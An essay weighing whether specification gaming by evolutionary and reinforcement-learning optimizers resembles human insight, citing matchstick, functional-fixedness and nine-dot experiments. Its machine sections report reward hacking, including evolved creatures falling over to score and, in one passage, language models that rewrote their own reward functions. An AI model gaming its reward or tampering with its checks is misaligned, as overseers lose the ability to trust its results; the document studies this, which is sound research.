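# Do Blind Optimizers Relax Constraints or Never Hold Them? Human Insight as a Model of Specification Gaming

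## The comparison between human insight and machine loophole-finding

In the psychology of problem solving, insight means solving a problem by changing how one represents it, typically after being stuck. In artificial intelligence, specification gaming means behaviour that satisfies a task's stated objective without achieving what the designer intended. The two look alike from the outside because each produces a solution that someone had ruled out, and researchers often describe specification gaming in terms suited to human insight. Whether those terms fit depends on whether the solution violates the solver's own assumption or the designer's.

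In a standard insight problem, the solver must make the false matchstick equation III = III + III true by moving a single stick. The solution is to turn the vertical stick of the plus sign on its side, making the plus an equals sign, so that the line reads III = III = III. Moving a stick from one numeral to another, the natural thing to try, doesn't work. In *Constraint Relaxation and Chunk Decomposition in Insight Problem Solving*, Knoblich, Ohlsson and colleagues (1999) attribute the difficulty to people assuming, as in ordinary arithmetic, that they may not change an operator at will and that an equation should specify a calculation, not merely state that a thing equals itself. The puzzle's rules include neither assumption. A solver who keeps to these assumptions reaches an impasse, with no idea what to try next, and on this theory gets out of it when the assumptions weaken.

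The machine case dates from 1994, when the computer graphics researcher Karl Sims bred simulated creatures. Their bodies were connected blocks, and small neural networks set the forces at their joints. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune et al., 2018), a collection of first-hand accounts with Sims among its authors, describes his attempt to evolve movement on land. Each creature had ten simulated seconds, and its score was its average speed over the ground. Sims hoped for clever limbs or snake-like motion, but the creatures became tall and rigid, and fell over. Some added a somersault, which carried them further. A stiff tower that pivots on its foot moves its centre of mass sideways by about half its height, so a taller body scores better without moving any joints. Sims prevented this by letting each creature settle to a stable height before scoring began.

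In both stories, the solution violated someone's assumption. The person solving the matchstick problem assumed that a plus sign stays a plus sign, and Sims assumed that anything covering ground quickly would be propelling itself. But the matchstick solver violated their own assumption, whereas the program that bred the creatures violated Sims's.

### Specification gaming

*Specification gaming*, by Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) at the AI company DeepMind, gives the term its usual definition, which is behaviour that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome". In one of its examples, a robot arm was supposed to learn to stack a red Lego brick on a blue one. The designers tied the reward to the height of the red brick's bottom face when the arm was not touching it, and the arm flipped the red brick over instead of stacking it. If the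 bricks are equally tall, both outcomes earn the same reward, because either way the red brick's bottom face is one brick's height above the table.

This definition concerns how a result relates to what somebody wanted. Krakovna and colleagues place the flipped brick on the same spectrum as Move 37, with which DeepMind's AlphaGo startled expert Go players in 2016, and they concede that they have no objective way to tell the two kinds of surprise apart. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) gives a similar working definition, under which an action games the specification if it scores highly and developers or users did not intend it. (Many authors call this "reward hacking".) Neither definition refers to how the system found the action, so calling something specification gaming leaves open whether it resembles insight.

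Researchers' descriptions are less neutral. Sims's *Evolved Virtual Creatures* presents outtakes that show "unexpected methods of cheating". *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a sequel to the 2018 collection with 26 further accounts from across machine learning, describes systems that "circumvent human-imposed design limitations". Lehman and colleagues credit digital evolution with "creative freedom from human preconceptions". That last phrase could mean that digital evolution lost those preconceptions or that it never had them, and only the first resembles what happens to the person with the matchsticks.

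### How a blind optimizer works

An evolutionary algorithm is a search procedure that starts with a population of *genotypes*, or coded descriptions of possible solutions, and copies, alters and selects them over many rounds. In Sims's system, a genotype was a network of instructions that specified the size of each block, the type of each joint and the wiring of the controller.

1. It builds a candidate from each genotype, here a body with its controller, and runs it in the simulated world.
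2. It computes a *fitness*, a single number that says how well the candidate did.
3. It applies *selection*: the genotypes with the highest fitness survive and the rest disappear. Sims typically kept a fifth of a population of 300.
4. It refills the population with copies of the survivors, combining some of them and making small random changes, or *mutations*, and returns to the first step.

Sims let this run for 50 to 100 generations at a time. His wishes entered the loop only through the encoding, the simulated world and the fitness number. The number is also easy to misread. In *EC surprising us again* (2026), a supervisor recounts asking a student to evolve soft robots with a standard genetic algorithm. The graph of the best fitness over the generations looked exactly as expected for a working run, and the surprise came only with a video of the winning robot.

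Reinforcement learning is learning by trial and error from a numerical reward. The learner, usually called an agent, has a *policy*, a rule that gives the probability of each possible *action* in each situation. It acts, the environment returns a *reward*, and an *update* changes the policy. One of the earliest update rules, REINFORCE, has a simple form. For each action *a* taken in situation *s*, it changes the policy's adjustable numbers θ by

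θ ← θ + α · R · ∇ log π(a | s)

where π(a | s) is the probability the policy gave to that action, R is the total reward of the episode, α is a small step size, and the last factor is the direction of change in θ that makes the action more probable. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) sums up the effect: actions that led to high returns gain probability and actions that led to low returns lose it. R is a bare number. If flipping the brick and stacking it earn the same R, nothing in the rule favours the one the designer had in mind, and the flip is the easier movement to hit upon.

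Reinforcement learning and evolutionary algorithms can both be described by their *search distribution*, the probability of trying each candidate next. In reinforcement learning, the policy determines this distribution. In an evolutionary algorithm, it depends on the current population and how the program mutates and combines genotypes. Both methods are also *blind optimizers*, meaning they vary candidates and keep those that score better, with no model of the designer's purpose.

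A blind process need not try everything with equal probability. Kronfeldner (2009), in *Darwinian ‘blind’ hypothesis formation revisited*, points out that some stretches of a genome mutate more often than others, yet biologists still call mutation blind, or "undirected", so long as a variant's usefulness has no influence on its chance of arising. The psychologist Donald Campbell, who proposed in 1960 that creative thought works by blind variation and selective retention, did not require randomness either. Simonton (2022), in *The Blind-Variation and Selective-Retention Theory of Creativity*, concedes this after having earlier equated blindness with randomness. Sims's mutations were also deliberately uneven, with small adjustments to a block's size more likely than drastic ones.

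A blind optimizer responds only to its own results, so it is also a misreading to take "blind" to mean that it ignores them. Halfway through training, an agent's policy already leans towards whatever has earned reward, so by the biologist's stricter test its variation is arguably no longer undirected. The optimizer is still blind to the purpose behind the reward, which is the sense that matters for the comparison with insight. But "blind" describes the training procedure, and not necessarily what it produces. A language model trained on a great deal of human writing may well represent what people want from a task, even if the rule that adjusted its parameters did not.

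### The argument against the comparison

A *constraint*, in what follows, is anything that keeps a searcher from trying some class of candidate solutions. A searcher *holds* a constraint, roughly, when the obstacle is a state of the searcher itself that could change. With those two terms the case against treating loophole-finding as insight takes four steps:

1. Insight consists in relaxing a constraint that the solver holds.
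2. A blind optimizer holds no counterpart of the designer's assumption.
3. Loophole-finding can be modelled as insight only where the searcher holds such a counterpart.
4. So insight is the wrong model for loophole-finding by blind optimizers.

Knoblich and colleagues observe that anyone who eventually solves the matchstick problem was able to solve it all along, so one has to explain both why the solver got stuck and why the solver got unstuck. The sticks and the rules stay the same, so the change must be in the solver. An assumption that first blocks the answer and then weakens explains both, which is the reason for thinking that insight relaxes a held constraint. Knoblich and colleagues describe relaxation as one of the mind's responses to persistent failure, and do not suppose that people do it on purpose. They also propose a second process, in which the solver stops seeing a familiar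 pattern as a unit and sees its parts, such as the two sticks that make up a plus sign. This process fits the four-step argument too, because the habit of seeing the plus sign whole also keeps certain moves from coming to mind and is also a state of the solver that can change.

The simplest way to support the claim that blind optimizers hold no counterpart of the designer's assumption is to list what Sims's program contained. It had genotypes, rules for mutating and combining them, a physics simulator and a fitness function. On the face of it, none of these amounts to "a creature should propel itself". Krakovna and colleagues give a further reason not to expect the assumption there. They argue that the mistaken assumptions behind specification gaming are seldom explicit and are more likely "details that simply never occurred to the designer". A designer would not have written such details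 into the program.

Lehman and colleagues describe a case in which two groups interpreted the same result differently. William Punch worked with physicists who wanted to find low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms. An evolutionary algorithm that used the physicists' own energy model as its fitness function placed all the atoms on a single point. The physicists asked why the algorithm had violated the laws of physics, and Punch's team asked why the physics model had not covered that case. The physicists knew that atoms cannot be stacked on one point, but their energy model did not include that law, and the algorithm had only the model to go on.

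Writing for Mind Matters (2018), a critic of such stories objected that Sims's programmed world had allowed somersaults from the start, whether or not anyone had noticed, and that a creature that learned to fly without any provision for flight would have been more impressive. The critic was disputing the idea that the creatures showed creativity, but the point about somersaults is correct and supports the four-step argument, because the search did not have to relax any constraint to reach the somersault. Sims's encoding did exclude some candidates. It built bodies from rectangular blocks, a limit the search could not relax, so no creature could have round wheels however long the program ran.

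Modelling something as insight requires a counterpart of the assumption because relaxation is a change, and a change needs an earlier state. A small child who has played with matchsticks but never met arithmetic might turn the stick in the plus sign on the first try. The answer would be correct, but few psychologists would call it an insight, since the child was never stuck and had no assumption to give up. A defender of the comparison might reply that the outcome is what counts, and Lehman and colleagues do define creativity by outcomes alone, as originality and effectiveness. Evolution easily meets that definition. The four-step argument is compatible with this, because it concerns how a searcher reaches a solution.

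The conclusion follows from the claims that the insight model requires something like the designer's assumption and that a blind optimizer has no counterpart to it. The account of human insight supports the first claim. An optimizer that starts without such an assumption could in principle acquire something like it while running, from its own reward history or from human data. The conclusion would not extend to that system without a new check for a counterpart.

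### What the two accounts predict

Whether a searcher relaxes a constraint or never held one affects which loopholes we should expect it to find first, how long they should take to find, and whether finding one should make the next easier. It also affects how we can fix the problem. Sims changed the test, which is the only remedy if the searcher never held the assumption. If a searcher does hold it, one could also try to keep the assumption from weakening.

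Knoblich and colleagues propose that people relax constraints of narrow scope before constraints of wide scope. People should find it easier to accept that a numeral can change than that an operator can, and hardest to accept a change in the form of the whole equation. The matchstick experiments supported this order. If machines found loopholes in the same way, solutions that violate shallow assumptions should appear early and those that violate deep assumptions late. If the machine never held the assumptions, the order should instead depend on how few changes separate a solution from the existing candidates and whether the score rises along the way, however outrageous the solution looks to a person. Falling over requires height and stiffness, while walking requires several joints to move in time with one another, so on this account we would expect falling to appear first. It did for Sims,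 although a single case of this kind cannot rule out much.

The two accounts imply different timing. If the optimizer never held the constraint, and each trial has the same small probability *q* of finding a loophole, the average wait is 1/*q* trials, and a hundred failures don't change the chance on the next trial. If failure relaxes the constraint, the chance should rise as failures accumulate. Robert Feldt's 1997 experiment, as Lehman and colleagues report it, shows how short the wait can be. Feldt was evolving software to brake aircraft landing on a carrier and expected the search to need many generations, but near-perfect solutions appeared almost at once. They applied a force so large that it overflowed the number meant to store it. The simulator sometimes recorded this as zero force, which counted as a perfectly gentle landing. There was no run of failures that could have weakened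 an assumption. A slow discovery would not establish relaxation, since *q* may just be small. A rising chance of success doesn't prove relaxation either, because real optimizers keep changing their search distribution, and reinforcement learning moves probability away from whatever has scored badly.

Knoblich and colleagues predicted that in people, "once relaxed, constraints stay relaxed", so finding one loophole could make the next easier to find. A search that never held a constraint has no relaxation to carry forward. Peter Krcah, building on Sims's work, tried to evolve jumping creatures by selecting for the greatest height their centre of gravity reached, and some evolved into tall towers that did not move. Krcah then measured how far the block that began lowest got from the ground. The next experiments produced a creature with a heavy head on a long pole, which kicked up its foot and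 toppled head first, for a nearly tenfold better score. The new measure is enough to explain this second exploit, because tall bodies can satisfy it by falling. An evolutionary run that starts from fresh random genotypes also inherits nothing from the run before, so it cannot build on an earlier exploit.

The prediction is easier to test in language models, because the same model can carry what it learned from one task to the next. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reviews a 2024 experiment by Denison and colleagues, who trained models on a sequence of tasks that were increasingly easy to game. Some of the models then rewrote their own reward functions, though they had not been trained to do so. This happened in fewer than one in a hundred cases, under a curriculum that may not arise naturally, but later training against gaming did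 not remove the behaviour. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues compared four pairs of openly available models before and after reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks, and found that the training raised the rate of specification gaming by between 32% and 170%. Such results are consistent with a constraint that stays relaxed once it has been relaxed, but they are equally consistent with a habit that reward has strengthened. Distinguishing the two would require evidence that the models held the constraint before the training began.

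## How people hold and relax a constraint

Psychologists cannot observe a person's assumptions directly either. They infer them from which problems people fail, how long people take to solve the others, and which unusual groups find a hard problem easy. The matchstick research tests representational change theory. Stellan Ohlsson, a psychologist at the University of Illinois at Chicago, published the theory's main idea in 1992.

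### From past experience to impasse

An unfamiliar problem usually resembles a familiar one, and the resemblance activates what a person knows about the familiar problem, including concepts, methods and constraints. Knoblich and colleagues define constraints as knowledge about what does and does not count as a solution. Their example is opening a door. People normally want the door intact afterwards, so breaking it down with an axe does not come to mind, even as an option to reject. Together, the activated concepts, methods and constraints define the set of possible solutions that the person searches.

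This is efficient as long as the new problem is like the old ones. When it isn't, the options the person considers may not include a solution. The person tries what seems reasonable, fails, and reaches an impasse, during which they appear to be doing nothing. If they keep attending to the problem, the failure may weaken one of the constraints. Other knowledge then becomes active and the set of options grows, as when someone facing a locked door in an emergency starts to look for an axe instead of a key. If the larger set contains a short solution, the person completes it quickly and without hesitation. This is why insight problems tend to end suddenly after minutes in which nothing seemed to happen.

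Knoblich and colleagues propose that *scope*, rather than a person's choice, determines which constraint weakens first. Scope is how much of the person's representation of the problem would change if the constraint were removed. They compare a representation to the tree diagram of a sentence's grammar, with small parts at the bottom and the whole at the top. A constraint that applies near the top has wide scope. Narrow constraints should relax first because small revisions should come more easily than large ones. They describe the probability of relaxation as inversely proportional to scope, but they have no unit of scope, so in practice they predict only an order.

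They call the second process *chunk decomposition*, the breaking up of a familiar pattern, or chunk. It concerns what a person sees, whereas constraint relaxation concerns what a person thinks is allowed. A chunk is loose if its parts are themselves meaningful patterns. The numeral VII is loose because its parts, a V and two I's, are also numerals. The numeral X is tight because a single slanted stick means nothing in arithmetic. Plus and equals signs fall in between. Loose chunks should break up sooner than tight ones. A solver might be willing to change a number and still not notice that an X consists of two sticks, one of which could slide.

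### The matchstick experiments

The puzzles use Roman numerals. The solver may move only one stick, may not throw it away, and may not count a slanted stick as a I. Someone who brings school arithmetic to such a puzzle holds three constraints, and has to relax at least one of them to solve it:

- The *value constraint*: a number may not change unless something else changes to compensate, as when one adds the same amount to both sides.
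- The *operator constraint*: plus, minus and equals signs may not change at will.
- The *tautology constraint*: an equation may not merely equate a thing with itself.

The value constraint applies to single numerals, the operator constraint to terms such as II + I, and the tautology constraint to the equation as a whole, so scope widens in that order. Knoblich and colleagues tested the effect of scope with four types of problem:

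- **Type A.** VI = VII + I becomes VII = VI + I when a stick moves from one numeral to the other. The move violates only the value constraint and breaks up only loose chunks.
- **Type B.** I = II + II becomes I = III − II when the upright stick of the plus sign joins the neighbouring numeral. The move violates the value and operator constraints, and the solver has to see the plus sign as two sticks.
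- **Type C.** III = III + III becomes III = III = III. The move violates the operator and tautology constraints, and the solver has to take apart one sign and assemble another.
- **Type D.** XI = III + III becomes VI = III + III when one stick of the X slides to form a V. Like type A, it violates only the value constraint, but it breaks up a tight chunk.

In Experiment 1A, 20 students at the University of Hamburg worked through two blocks of six problems. Each block had two problems of type A, two of type B and one each of types C and D, in random order. Before starting, the students practised reading Roman numerals from a screen, 375 times in all, to even out differences in reading speed. When they had a solution, they pressed a button and said it aloud. If it was wrong, they carried on with the same problem. If they hadn't solved it after five minutes, the experimenters ended the attempt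 and told them the solution.

| Problem type | Constraints to relax | Median time, first block | Median time, second block |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | value | 40 s | 33 s |
| B | value, operator | 155 s | 38 s |
| C | operator, tautology | 300 s (the cap) | 10 s |
| D | value (tight chunk) | 140 s | 42 s |

The median of 300 seconds for type C is the time limit. Knoblich and colleagues entered five minutes for anyone who had not solved a problem, so at least half of the students failed the first type C problem, and we don't know how long they would have needed. Otherwise, the results of the first block matched the predictions. Type B took longer than type A, and type C took longer than type B. The number of students who solved each type fell in the same order, and type D was harder than type A.

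The order of difficulty from type A to type C is weaker evidence for constraints than it looks, because the chunks also get harder. Type B requires breaking up a plus sign and type A does not, so chunks alone could explain why type B took longer. Types C and D provide better evidence. Type D involves the tighter chunks, yet type C took more than twice as long, even though its times were capped. Something other than chunks must make type C hard, and the operator and tautology constraints are the obvious candidates. Knoblich and colleagues made no prediction about this pair because they had no way to weigh a wide constraint against a tight chunk.

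They then repeated the first block with different problems and 38 people in Munich. The medians for types A to D were 43, 126, 300 and 104 seconds, close to those in Hamburg. A quarter of the Munich participants solved type C within 30 seconds, while the fastest quarter on type B took up to 57 seconds. At least half never solved type C. A constraint that gradually weakens under failure would not obviously produce this split, and some of the quick solvers may hardly have held the constraint. The Hamburg students showed no such split, though, so it could be due to chance.

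In the second Hamburg block, the differences between the types disappeared. Students solved types B, C and D much faster than before, while their times on type A hardly changed. Knoblich and colleagues had predicted this too, reasoning that a relaxed constraint stays relaxed, so every type should then be as easy as the easiest. The effect is large for a single earlier encounter, but the procedure makes it hard to interpret. At least half of the students had failed the first type C problem and then heard the answer from the experimenters. Their assumption about plus signs presumably weakened, but hearing the answer may have weakened it, rather than their own failure.

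The second type C problem, IV = IV + IV, was also easy to recognise because its three numerals are equal, as Luft, Zioga and colleagues (2017) remark of such problems in *Relaxing learned constraints through cathodal tDCS on the left dorsolateral prefrontal cortex*. A student who remembered the trick could reuse it without any lasting change in how they thought about equations. The median of 10 seconds fits this reading rather well. It is lower than the 33 seconds for type A, although the difference was not significant, and the theory predicts that type C should become only as easy as type A.

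The solution to Type A violates the value constraint, yet the students were no faster the second time. They may have relaxed the constraint within seconds the first time. Or, having just heard that they must move a stick, they may never have expected the numbers to stay fixed, in which case few of them held the value constraint when they began.

### Patients with frontal damage

If an assumption stops people from solving a problem, people who impose it less should do better on that problem, even if they do worse at most other things. *Better without (lateral) frontal cortex?* (Reverberi, Toraldo and colleagues, 2005) tested this on patients with brain damage. It combined the matchstick theory with the neuroscientist Chris Frith's proposal that the prefrontal cortex, particularly its upper outer part, narrows the possible responses to those that suit a task before a person selects one. Damage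 there should leave more responses open, including those that healthy people rule out.

The participants were 35 patients, each with a single damaged area visible on a brain scan, and 23 healthy people of similar age. Among the patients with damage to the side of the frontal lobe, 82% solved the type C problems, compared with 43% of the healthy people. According to Luft and colleagues, these patients did worse than healthy people on matchstick problems that put more load on working memory, so they had not simply become better solvers. Bieth, Facque and colleagues (2024) note in *Impaired creative cognition after surgery for an IDH-mutated glioma* that patients with damage near the midline of the frontal lobe also solved fewer problems than healthy people. If damage to the side had weakened the assumption, one would expect an advantage on the one type of problem where the assumption does most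 harm. But the patients with this damage were only part of the group of 35, and the difference was significant only at the 5% level.

Luft and colleagues looked for the same effect in healthy people. They passed a weak electric current through the scalp over the left dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, the upper outer region in Frith's proposal. Each of 60 volunteers received 15 minutes of a current that dampens activity there, a current that raises it, or a sham treatment, and worked on matchstick problems before and after. After the dampening current, six of 19 volunteers (32%) solved a type C problem, against one volunteer (5%) in each of the other two groups. The groups did not differ on any other type of problem. Luft and colleagues had specifically predicted the improvement on type C, which strengthens the evidence somewhat, but the result rests on very few solvers. They had also expected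 the dampening current to hurt performance on type B, as brain damage had, but the proportion of people who solved type B did not drop.

*Facilitate Insight by Non-Invasive Brain Stimulation* (Chi and Snyder, 2011) had earlier reported a similar benefit from stimulating a different area, the front of the temporal lobes. With a sham current, 20% of people solved an insight problem. Three times as many solved it when the current dampened the left side and excited the right. Reversing the two currents did not help. *Anodal transcranial direct current stimulation of the right anterior temporal lobe* (2017) used only the excitatory current on the right and found no significant effect on verbal insight problems. Constraints may therefore depend on several parts of the brain, or some of these effects may not be real. The samples were too small to rule out either explanation.

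Most research, however, links brain damage to lower creativity. Bieth and colleagues studied patients after surgery for a slow-growing brain tumour, about four-fifths of whom had frontal lobe damage. In one task, 26 patients and 26 healthy people had three minutes each to think of unusual uses for a car tyre, a knife and a bottle. The patients produced as many ideas as the healthy group, but judges who did not know which group an idea came from rated the patients' best ideas as less creative (2.60 against 2.99 on a five-point scale). The patients also gave more ordinary uses, such as using a bottle to hold water (0.73 per object, against 0.21 in the healthy group).

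That last figure seems to conflict with the idea that frontal damage frees people from convention. The surgery may not be the whole cause, since about half of the patients had also had chemotherapy and nearly three-quarters were taking drugs for epilepsy. Bieth and colleagues did not compare damage sites on this task, so the figure can't be tied to a particular part of the frontal lobe. The matchstick solver also does better by ignoring a constraint that the rules never included, whereas a participant told to give *unusual* uses has to keep applying that constraint to hold back the obvious answer. One speculative explanation for both results is that a brain that narrows down responses less effectively could help a person with the matchsticks and hinder them with the bottle.

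Abraham, Beudt and colleagues (2012), in *Creative cognition and the brain*, found that patients with damage to the side of the frontal lobe produced less original responses. Patients with damage at the very front of the brain, and those with damage deep inside it, in the basal ganglia, were better than healthy people at creating something new without falling back on prominent examples. Reverberi and colleagues also found an advantage in overcoming constraints, but in different patients. Kutsche, Taylor and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Neuroimaging Findings of Creativity and Brain Disease Onto a Common Brain Circuit*, reach a similar conclusion to Abraham and colleagues and suggest that the right frontal pole, at the front of the brain, may suppress creativity. Their evidence on focal brain damage comes from the patients Abraham and colleagues had tested, so it is not an independent confirmation.

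Other results concern flexibility more broadly. In *Effects of focal brain lesions on visual problem-solving*, Miller and Tippett (1996) asked 73 patients to find as many ways as they could to remove a set number of matchsticks from a pattern and leave a given shape. Patients with right frontal damage had particular trouble changing strategy. *Divergent Thinking Abilities in Frontotemporal Dementia* (2021) reviews studies of a disease that wastes the frontal and temporal lobes, and reports that the ability to produce varied ideas declined in every study. However, Kutsche and colleagues cite reports of patients with the disease who became more creative.

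None of these contrary studies used Knoblich's arithmetic problems, so they neither directly contradict the 82% figure nor replicate it. Bieth and colleagues, writing nearly twenty years later, cite only the study by Reverberi and colleagues on insight problems after the removal of frontal tumours, and call its conclusions confusing. The 82% result remains interesting, with one small study in healthy people to support it. Even if it is right, it supports only the narrow conclusion that a person can be less bound by one harmful assumption while being less creative overall.

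### Children who know what a tool is for

In 1945 the psychologist Karl Duncker described a problem in which people had to fix a candle to a wall using only a box of tacks and some matches. The solution is to empty the box and use it as a shelf. People find this much more easily when the box starts empty. Seeing it full of tacks makes them think of it as a container, an effect Duncker named *functional fixedness*. Researchers can easily measure the size of this effect by giving the same problem with and without the reminder of the object's usual use.

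German and Defeyter (2000), in *Immunity to functional fixedness in young children*, gave a version of this problem to 60 children aged five, six and seven. The task was to get a toy from a high shelf for a toy bear. The children had some building blocks, a few useless objects and a wooden box, and a tower of blocks was tall enough only if it stood on the upturned box. The blocks and other objects started inside the box for half of the children and beside it for the rest. Seven-year-olds who found the solution took 29 seconds on average when the box started empty and 115 when it started full. Six-year-olds took 51 and 114 seconds. Five-year-olds took 56 and 45 seconds, so the full box did not slow them down.

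Each group had only ten children, and the averages cover only those who solved the problem, just four in one group. German and Defeyter report larger repetitions with 100 children aged five and seven. When the box was empty, 65% of the five-year-olds and 89% of the seven-year-olds used it as a platform. When it was full, which reminded the older children what a box is for, the figures were 64% and 18%.

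Five-year-olds may escape fixedness because they have had less experience of boxes, and so have formed fewer habits about using them. Defeyter and German (2003), in *Acquiring an understanding of design*, tested this explanation by inventing tools that no child had seen before. One was a clear rod that switched on coloured lights when it went into a holder, and the other was a white stick that played a note when pushed into a box. The children had to free a toy animal from the middle of a transparent tube, and only one of these two tools was long enough to push it out. For some children it was the rod, and for others it was the stick.

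Defeyter and German compared 60 children who first saw what both tools were for with 60 who saw the same objects without a demonstration. After the demonstration, every child could say that one stick was for making light and the other for making music. The researchers then recorded whether each child first chose the tool that would work.

| Age | Chose the right tool first, after a demonstration | Chose the right tool first, with no demonstration |
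|---|---|---|
| Five | 75% | 75% |
| Six | 35% | 95% |
| Seven | 40% | 80% |

Since all the children had learned the tools' purposes a few minutes earlier, differences in experience with these tools cannot explain the result. The convention kept only the six- and seven-year-olds from choosing the right stick, so people can know a convention without being constrained by it.

Defeyter and German attribute the difference to how children understand purpose. They suggest that for a five-year-old, an object's function is whatever someone wants to do with it, so making music is one use of a stick among others. By about six, children come to think that an object is for whatever its maker designed it to do. This idea is harder to grasp because it involves one person's intentions about another person's wants. Once children have it, the designed purpose becomes central to how they think about the object,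 and a demonstration brings that purpose to mind at the expense of others.

When asked for uses of a brick, seven-year-olds tended to start with building a house and go on to building a wall, a school and a castle. Five-year-olds came up with such uses as stopping a door from blowing shut, and they produced more new uses overall. Both groups knew that bricks are for building, but only the older children organised their search around that knowledge.

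The age at which this happens is uncertain. In an earlier experiment with pencils and straws, Defeyter and German found that 80% of five-year-olds chose the right object without a demonstration and 60% did after one. With 20 children in each group the difference was not significant, but five-year-olds may still hold a weak constraint. Defeyter and German also discuss work by the psychologist Deborah Kelemen, who found some preference for the designed function in four- and five-year-olds, but no correlation between understanding design and functional fixedness. They reply that an early grasp of design may be too fragile to affect problem solving. That may be so, but their explanation ties fixedness to understanding design, so the missing correlation is a problem for it.

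Much younger children can show functional fixedness too. A Macmillan textbook describes an experiment by Barrett, Davis and Needham (2007) in which children of 12 and 18 months had to switch on a light with a tool. They managed with an unfamiliar tool, but failed to use a spoon in the new way the task required. Children of that age presumably have no theory of what designers intend, so familiarity seems to be enough to produce a constraint here, even if Defeyter and German are right that it isn't necessary.

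Young children are not freer in general, however. Cutting (2019) describes a task in which children must retrieve a small bucket from a tall, narrow tube. Most do not make the simple hook they need until they are about eight, and success rates are similar in other cultures. Tecwyn, of York St John University, likewise writes that children struggle to devise solutions to physical problems until around that age. A child who has never thought of making a hook is not held back by a belief about what bent wire is for. The hook may be hard to think of for other reasons, and lacking a constraint does not give the child the idea. In the toy-in-the-tube task, children did not have to come up with a tool, because the right stick was already on the table.

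### How close these groups come to never holding a constraint

The five-year-olds with the light and music sticks are the closest human example of never holding a constraint. A held constraint makes some class of options less likely. The demonstration lowered the rate of choosing the right tool by 60 percentage points among six-year-olds and 40 among seven-year-olds, but did not lower it among five-year-olds. The five-year-olds also reached for the right tool as quickly after a demonstration as without one, so there is no sign that they started with the constraint and overcame it. This applies only to the constraint that comes from an object's stated purpose, and the same children may well have held others.

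The frontal patients are a different case because they had learned arithmetic decades before their injury and presumably assumed then, like everyone else, that a plus sign stays a plus sign. If the damage removed that assumption, they lost a constraint they once held. But the 82% figure does not show that they lost it. They might have imposed it more weakly from the start, or imposed it as strongly as anyone and given it up sooner. Choosing between these explanations requires knowing whether the patients reached an impasse on the type C problems before they solved them.

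Luft and colleagues asked their volunteers whether each solution had come with a feeling of insight. If the dampening current had removed the constraint in advance, one might expect fewer reports of insight, because there would be no impasse to escape from. They found no difference between the groups, but only eight people solved a type C problem after the stimulation, so a difference would have been hard to detect. The reports are also a poor guide to whether someone escaped an impasse, since over half of the volunteers reported insight on first solving type A, the easiest kind.

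People with semantic dementia, who gradually lose their knowledge of what words and objects mean, are another possible comparison. Defeyter and German mention patients who can no longer say what a spoon is for but can still pick the right unfamiliar tool to lift a weight. They liken these patients to young children because both seem to reason from what an object can physically do. But the five-year-olds know what an object is normally used for and can say so when asked, whereas the patients have lost that knowledge.

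That knowledge also separates the five-year-olds from the program that evolved Sims's creatures. A child who uses the music stick to push out a toy can say that the stick is for making music, and a year later the same knowledge may make that use harder to think of. Sims's program contained no comparable knowledge of how a creature should move, so no reminder could have made it less likely to produce one that falls over.

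## Whether human insight is itself a kind of blind search

The matchstick results fit the claim that insight relaxes an assumption the solver holds, but a more famous puzzle fits it less well. Some psychologists argue that people get stuck on that puzzle because they search short-sightedly and run out of good moves, not because they are obeying an assumption. If that were true of insight in general, people would have more in common with Sims's program than the four-step argument allows.

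### The nine-dot problem

Nine dots form a square, in three rows of three. The task is to draw four straight lines through all of them without lifting the pen or retracing a line. In one solution, the first line runs along the top row and past its last dot, to where a fourth dot would be. The second slants back down through the right-hand dot of the middle row and the middle dot of the bottom row, ending below the left-hand column. The third goes up that column, and the fourth runs diagonally from the top left to the bottom right.

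*Conceptual recoding of new ideas during and after solution* (Ormerod, MacGregor and colleagues, 2022) puts the usual solution rate for the nine-dot puzzle below 5% after ten minutes. The traditional explanation, from the Gestalt psychologists, who studied how people see separate elements as wholes, is that the dots look like a square and solvers hesitate to draw outside it, although no rule forbids this. On this view, the edge of the square is a constraint that solvers hold, and telling them that they may cross it should make the puzzle much easier.

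Weisberg and Alba tested the effect of telling people to draw outside the square in 1981, as Burnham and Davis had in 1969. Kershaw and Ohlsson, in *Training for Insight*, report that in both studies the instruction worked only when combined with hints that gave away part of the solution, such as the starting point or the first line. Weisberg and Alba's participants did draw lines outside the square but often failed anyway, which is evidence against the objection that the instruction failed because it could not change an unconscious way of seeing the puzzle. Ormerod and colleagues describe a similar result with 40 people who said they had solved the puzzle before. Sixteen of them could not solve it again in two attempts, although 13 of those 16 drew lines beyond the dots, apparently remembering the insight without being able to use it.

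However, both early studies also found that people did better when the experimenters rearranged the dots so that they no longer looked like a square.

### Searching for the line that gains most

In 2001 MacGregor, Ormerod and Chronicle proposed an explanation that does not mention the square. On their account, a solver works roughly as follows:

1. The solver looks for the line that crosses the most new dots.
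2. The solver compares that number with a criterion, which is the number of dots left divided by the number of lines left.
3. If the line meets the criterion, the solver draws it and starts again from its end.
4. If no line meets the criterion, the solver may start to consider other kinds of line, including lines that leave the figure.

Suppose someone draws along the top row, down the right side and back along the bottom row. The table compares this attempt with the solution.

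| Line | Dots left | Lines left | New dots needed | New dots, staying inside | New dots, in the solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 4 | 2.25 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 6 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |

The two attempts score the same for the first three lines, so the solver who stays inside has no reason to change approach. That solver falls short only at the fourth line, which starts from the bottom left corner and cannot cross both remaining dots, the centre dot and the left-hand dot of the middle row. People who can picture several lines ahead should notice this sooner. Most people cannot picture that far ahead, and by the time they fail they have little idea which line was the mistake.

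If failure prompts people to look elsewhere, a puzzle that makes them fail sooner should be easier. Ormerod and colleagues tested this with a version of the nine-dot puzzle that allows only three lines. Each line has to cross three dots, but a second line that stays inside the square can cross only two new ones, so the solver falls short almost at once. The solution needs very long lines that meet at sharp angles far from the dots, which should make the puzzle harder for anyone reluctant to leave the square. Yet 24 of 69 people (35%) solved it, compared with 9 of 67 (13%) who began with the four-line version.

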